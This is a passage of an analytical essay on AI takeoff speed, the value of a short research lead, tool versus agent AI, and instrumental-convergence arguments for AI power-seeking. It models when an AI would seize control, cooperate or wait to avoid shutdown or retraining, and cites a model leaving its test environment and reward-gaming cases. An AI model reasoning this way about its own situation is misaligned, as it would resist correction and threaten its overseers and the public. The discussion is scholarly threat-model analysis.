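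*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* raises a different objection, that if people learn to build safe systems out of tools, others can probably use the same methods to build dangerous agents. Drexler wouldn't necessarily disagree, since the essay quotes him as saying that his model assumes concerns about agents are important. The AI services he describes could help one laboratory progress quickly without creating an independent agent, but they wouldn't prevent another laboratory from creating one.

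### Scientist AI and the move to agents

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors returned to non-agentic AI in 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty, so the system wouldn't give a confident answer when several theories fit the data equally well.

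Karnofsky's tool looks for the action that maximises P, whereas a Scientist AI would estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its basic job would not include ranking plans. A user could still rank them by asking how likely each of a thousand plans is to succeed and choosing the most likely one. If a program did the same and carried out the chosen plan, the program and the Scientist AI would together be an agent. The proposal therefore still depends on controlling what people connect to the system.

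Bengio and his co-authors suggested using a Scientist AI to help human scientists and to act as a guardrail for other companies' agents. The guardrail would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in the same year to develop the idea. The paper gave only a design and the reasoning behind it, so it could not show whether a Scientist AI would match the abilities of ordinary models.

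Commercial developers were instead moving toward agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says companies build agents because their customers want them. Gwern's economic argument had predicted this. The site also claims that training for effectiveness makes systems more driven, whether or not their makers want this, and mentions an OpenAI model that left its test environment to fix a broken test. That example shows a system taking a step nobody had planned in order to finish a task, but showing that a system has lasting goals of its own would take more evidence.

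Competition could push developers towards agents even if they all preferred tools. A reader of *Dreams of Friendliness* argued in 2008 that an AI that can only advise people affects the world very slowly, so anyone who built one might be overrun by someone else's robots. Another reader replied that researchers who could cooperate on safe AI could also agree to build only oracles. Without an agreement, how far a cautious developer falls behind depends on how much waiting for people slows its research.

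Suppose human checks delay the leader by five days for every amount of progress that would have taken a year at the old pace. A rival follows the same path 30 days behind and does no checking. The leader loses five days of its calendar lead with each such year of progress, so the rival catches up after six of them. Faster research makes this happen sooner but doesn't change how much progress the leader makes before it is caught.

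| Speed-up factor without checks | Leader's factor with checks | Time until the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | about 3 years |
| 10 | 8.8 | about 8 months |
| 100 | 42 | about 7 weeks |
| 3,650 | 72 | about 31 days |

At a factor of two, the leader can check everything for years and stay ahead. At a factor of 3,650, it spends nearly the whole month waiting for its own staff to finish their checks, and the rival overtakes it less than a day after starting. Checks on this scale also limit the leader to a factor of 73, however good its AI becomes, so a one-day lead could never be worth more than about ten weeks. A day could be worth decades only if people stopped approving most of the steps.

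These figures count only the time research spends waiting. A developer could let work continue during a check and undo it if the check fails, though that means acting on results nobody has approved. It could also hand the checking to a system such as Bengio's guardrail. If automated checks took one hour per year of progress, a 30-day lead would cover the checks for 720 years of progress instead of six. The checks would then use up very little of the lead, but people would be relying on the checker's judgement instead of their own.

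## 2014–2016: Bostrom and Harris on what a short lead is worth

Handing the checks to a machine only helps if the research itself can go fast. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tried to work out how fast it could go by asking how long it would take to get from a machine at the *human baseline* to one with *strong superintelligence*. The human baseline is roughly what a typical adult can do with today's books and computers, and strong superintelligence is far beyond the combined ability of everyone alive.

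### Effort divided by difficulty

His answer starts from a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the skilled design work that goes into improving the system. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve, and it can rise or fall as the work proceeds. The difficulty of a jigsaw puzzle changes in a similar way, since people find the corners and edges quickly, slow down in the middle, and speed up again when few pieces remain.

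Bostrom says the equation is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms. Still, it separates two reasons progress might accelerate: more work goes in, or the work gets easier.

A project's staff, the rest of the world and the AI system itself can all contribute to improving the system. Bostrom's *crossover* is the point where the system contributes more than everyone else combined. A project speeds up mainly by hiring people and buying computers until the crossover, after which each gain in the system's intelligence adds substantially to the work on the next gain.

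Suppose that the system does all the work, that it applies its whole intelligence I to the job, and that recalcitrance stays at a constant k. Then

dI/dt = I/k, which gives I = A × e^(t/k)

where A is the starting level. This is exponential growth, with a doubling every 0.69k. A fixed team of people facing the same recalcitrance would add the same amount of intelligence every month, so the exponential comes entirely from the system joining the work.

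With steady doubling, a one-day lead is worth the same at every date, and its value depends on k. If capability used to double every 18 months, ten years of progress is six and two-thirds doublings. To fit these into a day, capability would have to double every 3.6 hours. Bostrom thinks the doubling time could be seconds in some scenarios where all the improvement is in software, but nothing in the equation makes one value of k more likely than another.

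In his second case, recalcitrance falls. Bostrom starts from a rough historical trend in which capability doubles every 18 months, and assumes that a constant outside effort c produces it. If constant effort yields ever larger gains, recalcitrance must be falling, in this case as 1/I. Once the system's own work counts too,

dI/dt = (c + I) / (1/I) = (c + I) × I

At the crossover I equals c, so the total effort is twice what it was. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and the three after that take 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. Intelligence becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover. Bostrom didn't expect this in reality, because recalcitrance would stop falling as the system approached the physical limits of computing, if not sooner.

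The value of a lead in this model changes over time. About 19 hours before the end, the leader is 1,000 times as capable as it was at the crossover. The table shows three possible rivals at that moment, counting each doubling as 18 months of progress at the old pace.

| Rival's delay | Rival's capability (crossover = 1) | Leader's progress lead |
|---|---|---|
| One day | about 440 | 21 months |
| One month | 25 | 8 years |
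| Six months | 3.8 | 12 years |

The six-month lead is about 180 times as long as the one-day lead but worth only seven times as much, because nearly all of the speedup is recent. A one-day lead becomes worth ten years only in the last 15 minutes, when the model is least believable.

The runaway also depends on effort having stayed constant while capability doubled. If effort had also been doubling every 18 months, the same history would imply constant recalcitrance, and the second case would become the first. The dispute is therefore about how quickly research gets harder. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and the system improves by the same amount each month, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

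### Why the last step might be easy

Bostrom had several reasons for expecting low recalcitrance around the human baseline. A system that understood text as well as a ten-year-old, but read at computer speed, could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. A million dollars could buy thousands of times as much hardware for a program that ran on one PC. Progress might also depend on a single missing insight, in which case the system could jump from below human level to far above it as soon as someone had the idea.

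He also borrowed an argument from Yudkowsky. The gap between a dull person and Einstein may be tiny on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, even though it looks huge to us. AI might therefore take decades to reach the bottom of the human range and then only a month to reach the top.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls these arguments circular because each assumes fast progress somewhere in order to derive a fast takeoff. It argues that the speed of takeoff depends on how long researchers take to design the next version, even if a finished system may read very quickly. A promising project would also already be using about as much hardware as it could get. As for Einstein, a short distance on some scale of intelligence needn't take a short time to cross. A commenter replied that distance and time should at least be correlated.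 That seems right, but a loose correlation isn't enough to determine whether the crossing would take a month or ten years.

The development of language models has since supported the essay's points about reading and hardware. Developers trained these models on a large part of the internet, using some of the biggest computers available, well before the models could do research. That left no large body of unread text for a human-level system to discover. A missing insight could still produce a sudden jump, but the case for a jump now rests mostly on the system's own contribution to research.

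### Whether a rival would have started

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last, and drew conclusions about how many projects would be going through one at the same time.

| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do during it | Projects in takeoff at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Test policies, train experts, negotiate treaties | Very probably several |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use existing institutions, but hardly build new ones | Could go either way |
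| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Little beyond what they had prepared in advance | Almost certainly one |

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. Many people now call a transition of several years a "slow takeoff", but it would be moderate on his scale.

The last column depends on how far behind the second project is. To get a sense of this gap, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important.

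| Technology | Gap between the first and the second |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 60 months |

Each of these gaps is longer than a fast takeoff. If a project goes from human level to superintelligence in a week, and its rival reaches human level a month after it did, the leader finishes about three weeks before the rival begins. A six-month takeoff would have overlapped with the rival's in three of the six cases, and a ten-year takeoff in all of them.

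This argument works with ordinary leads of months. It doesn't require a one-day lead to be worth much, and it gives less support to that claim. If two projects began week-long takeoffs a day apart, their takeoffs would overlap for most of the week. To finish before a rival one day behind had started, the leader would have to complete its takeoff in under a day.

One project can end up far ahead even if its takeoff overlaps with a rival's. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, with a rival six months behind. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover.

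A faster project will become dominant only if other conditions also hold, one of which is that its rival can't copy the result. Bostrom notes that the slower side in his examples often benefited from spies and public information, and that seeing an invention work encourages others to attempt it. But he also argues that a follower too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, and that an AI made of perfectly loyal parts has no unhappy employees for competitors to bribe.

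A secret that consists only of ideas can last for years. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer analogy to AI than bombs are, because they need no new factories. Cryptographers in the British government knew two of the main methods of public-key cryptography by the early 1970s, before academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978. The government doesn't seem to have gained much power over anyone from this lead.

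The leader also has to use its advantage before the rival catches up. The United States was the only country with fission bombs for four years, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building one. A superintelligence might be able to stop its rivals, and Bostrom argued separately that it would want to, but the length of the takeoff doesn't establish either claim.

### Harris's 500,000 years

Bostrom also calculated in his book that a simulated human brain running a million times faster than a biological one could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Harris (2016) gave similar numbers in *Can We Build AI Without Losing Control Over It?*, a TEDSummit talk whose recording has had more than six million views on TED's website.

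According to TED's transcript, Harris asked the audience to imagine an AI no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. He inferred from the speed of its circuits that it would think a million times faster than they do, and so would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work every week. In the same talk, he equated a six-month lead with 500,000 years.

Both figures come from the same multiplication:

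1 week × 1,000,000 ≈ 19,200 years

6 months × 1,000,000 = 500,000 years

Harris's estimates for a week and for six months both depend on his assumption that the AI would think a million times faster than people, so they aren't two separate pieces of evidence. If the true factor were a thousand, a week would yield 19 years of work and six months would yield 500. At Harris's factor, one day would yield about 2,700 years. The claim that a developer one day ahead would be decades ahead is more modest. A factor of 7,300, less than 1% of the one Harris assumed, would make a day's lead worth 20 years.

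The million-fold speedup is doubtful, because circuit speed is not the same as thinking speed. Bostrom gives the relevant numbers. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. But a brain has nearly 100 billion neurons, all working at once. Even on the generous assumption that a processor could do one neuron's work in a single cycle, it could keep up with only ten million neurons. Simulating a brain at normal speed would then take about 10,000 processors, and simulating it a million times faster would take ten billion.

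Thinking speed therefore depends on how much hardware a project has and how well it can divide the work. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* notes that many algorithms gain little from extra processors unless someone finds a way to split them into steps that can run at the same time. A million-fold difference in speed may eventually be possible, but Harris's comparison of circuits doesn't establish that the first human-level system would have one.

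### Thinking time and progress

Even if the AI did think a million times faster, 500,000 years of thinking would not produce 500,000 years of progress. Researchers test their ideas and use the results to come up with new ones, and faster thinking shortens only some of these steps.

Let w be the share of a project's original time that goes on things that don't speed up, and let thinking become s times faster. Then

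overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

This is the limit that Gwern described for human decisions, now applied to everything else that takes time. With Harris's million for s, it gives:

| Share of time that doesn't speed up | Overall speed-up | Lead of six months | Lead of one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 500,000 years | 2,700 years |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 500 years | 2.7 years |
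| 1% | 100 | 50 years | 100 days |
| 10% | 10 | 5 years | 10 days |
| 50% | 2 | 1 year | 2 days |

If only one hour in ten were spent waiting, Harris's 500,000 years would shrink to five. For a day to be worth ten years, a year of research at the old pace could include at most about two hours and 24 minutes of waiting.

Experiments are the most obvious thing to wait for. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. Physicists could not have detected it in 1964 by thinking faster, because nobody had the necessary evidence. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence, and it might well skip many experiments that people would need, but it would still have to find out which of its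 inferences were wrong.

Computing time is another limit. If a researcher who thinks a million times faster than a person started a week-long training run, the wait would feel like nearly 20,000 years. Buying more computers might shorten the run, but thinking harder would help only if it led to a better way of training.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* points out that advanced factories can't speed anything up until someone has built them with today's slower ones. Commenters disagreed, and one cited Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory, receives proteins by post, and has molecular machines a few days later. A further comment described tiny machines that double in number every 100 seconds and build a million nuclear missiles in about two hours, using uranium from the sea. Another commenter looked up how much uranium seawater contains. On those figures,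 one warhead would take nearly two cubic kilometres of water, and a million would take about half the Mediterranean.

Some steps also have to come in order, a point Luuk makes about laboratory science. A laboratory with a thousand times as many test benches can run a thousand experiments at once, but it doesn't get any single result sooner, and it can't run the second experiment in a series until it knows the result of the first.

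Finally, each additional year of research may produce less than the one before, even when nothing has to wait. Suppose each advance takes as much research as all the previous ones together. After a year on Harris's assumption, the leader has done a million years of research and a rival six months behind has done 500,000, so the leader is one advance ahead.

### A simulated researcher

The table above is based on a fixed set of experiments, but a better researcher would choose better experiments and need fewer of them. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, built a simulation that measures how much sooner an agent finishes its discoveries if it is better at choosing what to test.

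The agent faces 100 real hypotheses, some of which it already knows to be true, and in most scenarios a number of useless ones. A run goes as follows:

1. The agent picks a hypothesis. With probability β it picks the one that would help most, and otherwise it picks at random. β is its intelligence.
2. It tests the hypothesis. This takes the same amount of time however intelligent the agent is.
3. If the result helps, the agent keeps it, which may make further hypotheses testable. If not, it has wasted the time.
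4. The run ends when no real hypothesis is left that the agent could test.

Luuk compared a "regular" agent with a β of 0.1 to a "superintelligent" one with a β of 0.9, running each scenario 100 times. In the easy scenario, both agents started with 70% of the real hypotheses confirmed, and there were no useless ones. The regular agent took 22 units of time on average to make its last useful discovery and the superintelligent one took 12, making it 1.8 times as fast. The hard scenario added three useless hypotheses for every real one. The regular agent then took 98 units and the superintelligent one 13, making it 7.5 times as fast.

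The superintelligent agent took about as long in both scenarios, and its advantage grew because the other agent slowed down. So a large advantage over a rival doesn't have to mean fast progress. Luuk thinks people who argue for a fast takeoff often assume both without explaining how they can both be true. Intelligence helps most when there are many bad ideas to avoid, but if each test is slow, even an agent that avoids them all has to wait while it tests the good ones.

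A short formula explains most of the result. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses would help, an agent picks a useful one with probability

β + (1 − β) × r

When half of the hypotheses would help, this is 0.95 for the superintelligent agent and 0.55 for the regular one, a ratio of 1.7. When only one in twenty would help, the ratio is 6.2. The ratio approaches but never exceeds 0.9/0.1, or 9, as useful hypotheses become rarer.

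That ceiling of 7.5 follows from the two values of β that Luuk chose. Against an agent that picks almost entirely at random, the same superintelligent agent was 23 times as fast in the hard scenario. The 7.5 is therefore not an estimate of how much better a real AI would be than a human researcher. If we treated it as a speed-up factor, a one-day lead would be worth about a week.

The simulation leaves out much of what people who expect a fast takeoff care about. The agent's β never rises, so it can't become a better researcher by doing research. Luuk replies that discoveries that open up further hypotheses represent self-improvement on a small scale, but these give the agent more to test without making it better at choosing. The agent also can't invent a faster test or run several at once, and there are no races between agents. Only tests take time, so thinking speed plays no part and the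 simulation can't refute Harris's claim about speed.

### Research that happens on computers

The natural reply is that AI experiments, unlike those in particle physics, are mostly programs, so a system that improves AI software can do nearly all its work without lab work or manufacturing. Bostrom made a similar point about very fast minds. He expected them to prefer digital work because the physical world would seem so slow to them. For example, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the floor to a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours.

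Luuk accepts much of this reply. In the simulation, the superintelligent agent finishes in 10.5 units of time in the digital scenario, where each test takes one unit, and in 979 units in the physical scenario, where each test takes 100. Most of the difference comes from the slower tests, though the hypotheses also interact in more complicated ways in the physical scenario. The superintelligent agent's advantage over the regular agent is nearly the same in both scenarios, at 8.6 and 8.9 times.

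Required approvals affect the superintelligent agent's advantage more than the difference between digital and physical tests does. When Luuk made ten of the most important digital tests take 20 times as long, to represent mandatory authorization, the superintelligent agent's time rose from 10.5 units to 51.5. The regular agent's time rose from 90 to 146, so the advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8. The superintelligent agent slowed proportionally more because it had wasted so little time before.

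Software research still needs computing time, though, and its steps often depend on one another. Suppose a year of progress at the old pace takes a chain of 100 experiments, each building on the last. Ten years then takes 1,000, which fit into one day only if each takes less than a minute and a half. If better choices shortened the chain by a factor of 7.5, the figure from Luuk's hard scenario, each experiment could take about eleven minutes. Many code tests and some experiments on very small models finish in that time. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so a one-day lead could be worth ten years only if the small experiments reliably showed what would work in large models.

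## 2014–2024: Whether a goal-directed system would use its advantage

A project can be far ahead of everyone and still not use its lead. The United States, for example, had a nuclear monopoly for four years after 1945. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, there was serious discussion at the time of what to do with it, since it could in theory have made the United States an unchallengeable world government. One option, which the United States did not take, was to build up the arsenal, threaten to use it, and carry out a nuclear strike if the threats failed.

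According to Bostrom, the United States had a decisive strategic advantage and held back from using it, which raises the question of why an AI would behave differently. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's notes on the relevant chapter of his book, lists what he thought could restrain a leader: a limited desire for gains, decision rules that don't aim for the maximum, uncertainty, trouble coordinating, and the drawbacks of a takeover.

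Bostrom pointed out that few people would bet everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, and few states would risk all their territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much. People also tend to stop looking once they find an option that is good enough. An AI might not share either tendency. If its goal were to make as many paperclips as possible, the second trillion would count for as much as the first.

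The other three concern the takeover itself. A government can't be sure how strong its rivals are. Conspirators have to fear that a smaller group among them might later overthrow the rest. For the United States, the moral, economic, political and human consequences of starting a nuclear war were too severe. A superintelligent system might forecast its rivals' moves better than any government could, its copies might all share one goal, and a takeover through computer networks could harm it much less than a war would. The moral consequences would restrain it only if it cared about the people who would suffer.

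So an AI may lack the restraints that worked on the United States. But it would also need a reason to take control.

### The chess robot

The usual answer is instrumental convergence. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a harmless goal doesn't make a system harmless. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute version, he imagines a powerful robot that cares only about playing chess:

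1. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to stop them.
2. If someone gives it a different goal, it will play less chess, so it has a reason to protect the goal it has.
3. A better algorithm would improve its play from then on, so it has a reason to improve itself.
4. More computers and energy would also help, and nothing in its goal counts against taking them from other people.

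Omohundro concluded that the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the first step to his friends, while very smart adults still disputed it.

Real chess programs do none of this, because they model only the board, not the power switch. The argument applies to systems that understand their own situation, can act on it, and judge their actions by the results in the world. Omohundro also described his drives as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, so his claim is about carelessly designed systems.

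In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the argument into a general thesis. He listed five intermediate goals that would help achieve a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. He thought the word "drive" was misleading, since most people have good reason to file a tax return without having a drive to do it.

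He paired this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If that is right, a system whose goal is to make paperclips wouldn't give it up merely because it became more intelligent.

Several of Bostrom's qualifications depend on who is ahead. If an agent starts late, its rivals may already control everything worth taking. If it lacks technology that makes resources easy to acquire, getting more may not be worth the effort. The reasons to seek power are strongest for an agent with open-ended goals that is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Bostrom thought that for such an agent, a further gain in intelligence could determine who shapes the future. A large lead therefore strengthens a system's reasons to seek power as well as its ability to get it.

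### One outcome or three

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a version of the thesis. They used a standard model of decision-making in which an agent moves between states and a *reward function* gives each state a number. The agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, is optimal if no other policy would collect more reward.

A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can go to outcome A and stay there, or go to a hub, from which it can choose outcome B, C or D and stay there. The four outcomes have rewards of 9, 4, 2 and 1 in some order, and the agent doesn't mind taking an extra step. In six of the 24 possible orders, A has the reward of 9. In the other 18, B, C or D has it. So the hub is the better choice for 75% of these reward functions, and the same holds for any four different numbers.

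Turner and colleagues use this kind of relabelling to define "most reward functions". If a reward function favours the smaller set of outcomes, swapping the outcomes around produces at least as many reward functions that favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. If A is being switched off, and B, C and D are three things the agent could do while running, most reward functions favour staying on. With 99 outcomes beyond the hub, 99 in 100 would favour staying on.

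They define the *power* of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck with one outcome can expect a reward of 1/2. With a choice of two outcomes, it can expect 2/3, and at the hub, where it has three, it can expect 3/4.

The theorem assumes that the agent has found the optimal policy, so it can't be mistaken about its environment. It also assumes that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, with different states in the same arrangement, and that the agent cares about the future. If the agent cares only about its next step, and rewards are independent of each other, then A and the hub are equally likely to be the better choice.

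The proof doesn't show that a trained AI system will seek power, and Turner and colleagues leave learned policies to future work. Developers look for reward functions that produce useful behaviour rather than choosing them at random, and they may succeed even if such functions are rare. A trained system may also fall short of the optimal policy, or end up pursuing something other than the reward its developers used.

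The count also depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. If the reward function distinguishes between being switched off on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, there are three ways to be off and three ways to be on, so the majority disappears. Even where the majority is real, keeping three options open does not amount to taking over the world.

### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine a similar question. Gallow considers a superintelligent agent whose basic desires are assigned at random, and finds that it would still be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave more options open later.

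To see why chance matters, suppose an agent has three actions. Two lead to known outcomes, and the third is a coin toss between two further outcomes. If the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, each known outcome is the best choice about 35% of the time, and the coin toss about 29%. The coin toss is worth the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be very high than a single random number.

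The bias in this example is small, and it could favour or discourage a takeover. An attempt with a 5% chance of success leaves almost everything to chance, but a system that could take control with near certainty might remove the uncertainty that rivals create. Gallow finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that these results give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

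That seems right for random desires, but they may be the wrong test. If desires are assigned at random, an agent that likes having ten factories is no more likely than any other agent to like having eleven. People train AI systems to produce *more* of something, such as working code or profit, and resources help with nearly all goals of that kind. So Gallow's results could understate how strongly the systems companies build would seek resources.

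There is also an objection to the second bias. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If the chess robot lets someone turn it into a checkers robot, it isn't neglecting its goal afterwards, because its goal is no longer chess. But before the change, a robot that ranks its options by how much chess they lead to would still rank this one low. For safety, whether the robot would resist the change matters more than whether accepting it would be *irrational*.

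### Coherence without goals

Both the theorem and Gallow's results assume an agent that already pursues something. Omohundro thought powerful systems would become such agents by removing their own inconsistencies. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle. According to a theorem from economics, an agent without such inconsistencies behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, its *utility*, and chose the action with the highest average utility. This kind of reasoning is called a *coherence argument*.

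Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, accepted the theorem but denied that we can learn anything about goals from it, because, he argued, all behaviour maximises *some* utility function. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that gives it a 1 whenever it does what it was going to do anyway, and a 0 otherwise. If it breaks down at noon, we can pick a function that gives the highest score for breaking down at noon. The traveller going in circles is also coherent if they value the trip itself. So a perfect maximiser needn't seek resources or resist being switched off.

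This works because the utility function can depend on anything that happens, including the agent's own actions. If it could depend only on how the world ends up, such as the number of paperclips in it, most twitching robots would no longer count as maximisers. But then we have assumed that the agent cares about how the world ends up, which the coherence argument was supposed to establish. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees with Shah that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour.

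Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that coherence arguments still give a reason to expect systems to become more goal-directed. A system that sometimes pursues an outcome and sometimes undoes its own work could get more of that outcome by becoming consistent. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* likewise describes Shah's argument as technically sound but missing an important connection. Both replies seem compatible with what Shah showed, because pressure towards consistency can strengthen a goal that a system partly has but can't give a goal to a system that has none.

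Training is a more likely source of goal-directed behavior than the theorem. Developers reward an AI that writes code when the tests pass, and one that makes no progress scores badly. Shah himself expected people to build goal-directed systems, for reasons unrelated to the theorem. But training on tasks that last an hour rewards a system for the result of each task, and may not give it goals that extend any further.

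### From useful to worth doing

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the argument runs together three claims:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power.
3. They will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Only the third claim would lead to catastrophe, and he thinks its defenders mostly argue for the first. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* finds a related gap in Bostrom's version of the argument, which depends on what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. Buying a lottery ticket raises someone's chance of affording a house, but it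 isn't a good way to pursue that goal.

Defenders usually reply that an AI's goals might be badly wrong. Thorstad grants that this happens on a small scale. One system, rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. But he points out that these were very simple systems, whereas language models understand a great deal about human values. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

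This is evidence against the old picture of a superintelligence that misunderstands its instructions, but it is much weaker evidence about motives. A model can answer a hypothetical case correctly without setting back any goal it may have, and even a system that planned to take over would have reason to do so.

### Seize, cooperate or wait

Thorstad's third claim depends on how a system would weigh a chance of total control against what it could get by cooperating. Suppose it can either cooperate and receive 1% of all resources, or try to seize everything, with a 5% chance of success and nothing if it fails.

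If value is proportional to resources, cooperating is worth 0.01 and seizing is worth 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so seizing is better. If value is the square root of resources, cooperating is worth √0.01 = 0.1 and seizing is still worth 0.05, so cooperating is better. A system with square-root values is *risk-averse* about resources because it values the first 1% much more than the last 1%.

Both systems could otherwise have the same final goal, and either could start or stop cooperating if its estimate of which option better served that goal changed. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and which cooperates with people because that yields the most digits. It would stop cooperating once it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity, so years of earlier good behaviour would be weak evidence that it would continue to cooperate.

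A system can also wait. Suppose it has a 50% chance of still running with the same goals after six months, because its developers might shut it down, retrain it or replace it. Its chance of a successful takeover might rise to 30% if its lead grows, or fall to 1% if the lead shrinks.

| Option | Value proportional to resources | Value as square root of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate for 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
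| Seize now | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wait, then seize with a larger lead | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Wait, then seize with a smaller lead | 0.005 | 0.005 |

If the lead is growing, both systems should wait. If it is shrinking, the first system should try to seize control now, even though it will probably fail, because its chances will never be better. The risk-averse system should accept the 1% soon, since people have less reason to offer anything to a system that is losing its advantage.

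In general, waiting beats seizing now if

(chance of lasting until then) × (chance of success then) > (chance of success now)

If there is a 10% chance each month that the developers shut down or replace the system, it benefits from waiting only when its chance of success grows by more than 11% a month. The lead formula implies that waiting can help while research is accelerating, but not once a rival has stolen the leading model or progress has reached a ceiling.

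Very fast research could also make the leading system obsolete within a week. Its successors' lead would be of no use to it unless they shared its goals. A system that expected this would have to act quickly, settle for a deal, or influence its successors' goals. This is one reason to take Bostrom's second item, keeping one's final goals, more seriously in AI research than elsewhere.

Thorstad's point about the bank can be added to the same calculation. Let h be how bad the system considers the harm to people, on the scale where owning everything is worth 1. For a system that values resources in proportion to their amount, seizing them with a 5% chance of success is worth 0.05 × (1 − h), so cooperating for 1% is better if h exceeds 0.8. If seizing were certain to succeed, h would have to exceed 0.99. A moderate concern for people could therefore restrain a system with a small chance of success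 but fail to restrain the same system once it is far ahead.

### Caution and deals

This suggests that people could make AI systems more cautious and offer them better terms. The smallest share that would make cooperation as good as seizing depends on both.

| Chance that seizing succeeds | Share needed if value is proportional | Share needed if value is the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
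| 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

If an attempt to seize control had a 5% chance of success, a risk-averse system would accept a deal worth a twentieth of what a risk-neutral one would demand. At 90%, the two would demand similar amounts because the attempt would carry little risk. Caution about resources is therefore most useful while a system's lead is small, which is also when the system would accept the smallest offer.

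A limited goal isn't complete protection either. Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop unless checking has a drawback for it or it has something better to do. A very cautious system could also treat people who might switch it off as a risk to remove.

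The calculations above also assume that people keep the bargain. If the risk-averse system thinks there is only a 40% chance that it will receive its 1%, cooperating is worth 0.04, and seizing is the better choice. If seizing has a 5% chance of success, cooperating is better only when the system is more than 50% confident that it will receive the 1%.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international organisation. The Soviet Union refused because it expected the other members to outvote it. An AI that gave up its chance of taking control would similarly depend on institutions run by others.

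People would also need assurance that the system wouldn't take its 1% now and try to seize the rest later. Bostrom suggested that an agent might solve this by adopting a new final goal of honouring its commitments and letting others verify that it had done so. Omohundro, crediting Carl Shulman, described a hostile use of the same ability, in which an agent makes itself value revenge so that others believe its threats. Verification is difficult because, as Thorstad notes, even current systems are hard to interpret. A developer can't yet inspect a model and confirm that it would keep a promise after gaining the power to break it.

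## 2018–2025: Models of how fast automated research would go

Whether a system gains by waiting depends on how fast its lead grows. Between 2018 and 2025, several researchers tried to calculate that speed, and the dispute relied less on analogies with reactors and apes and more on a few quantities that people can try to estimate.

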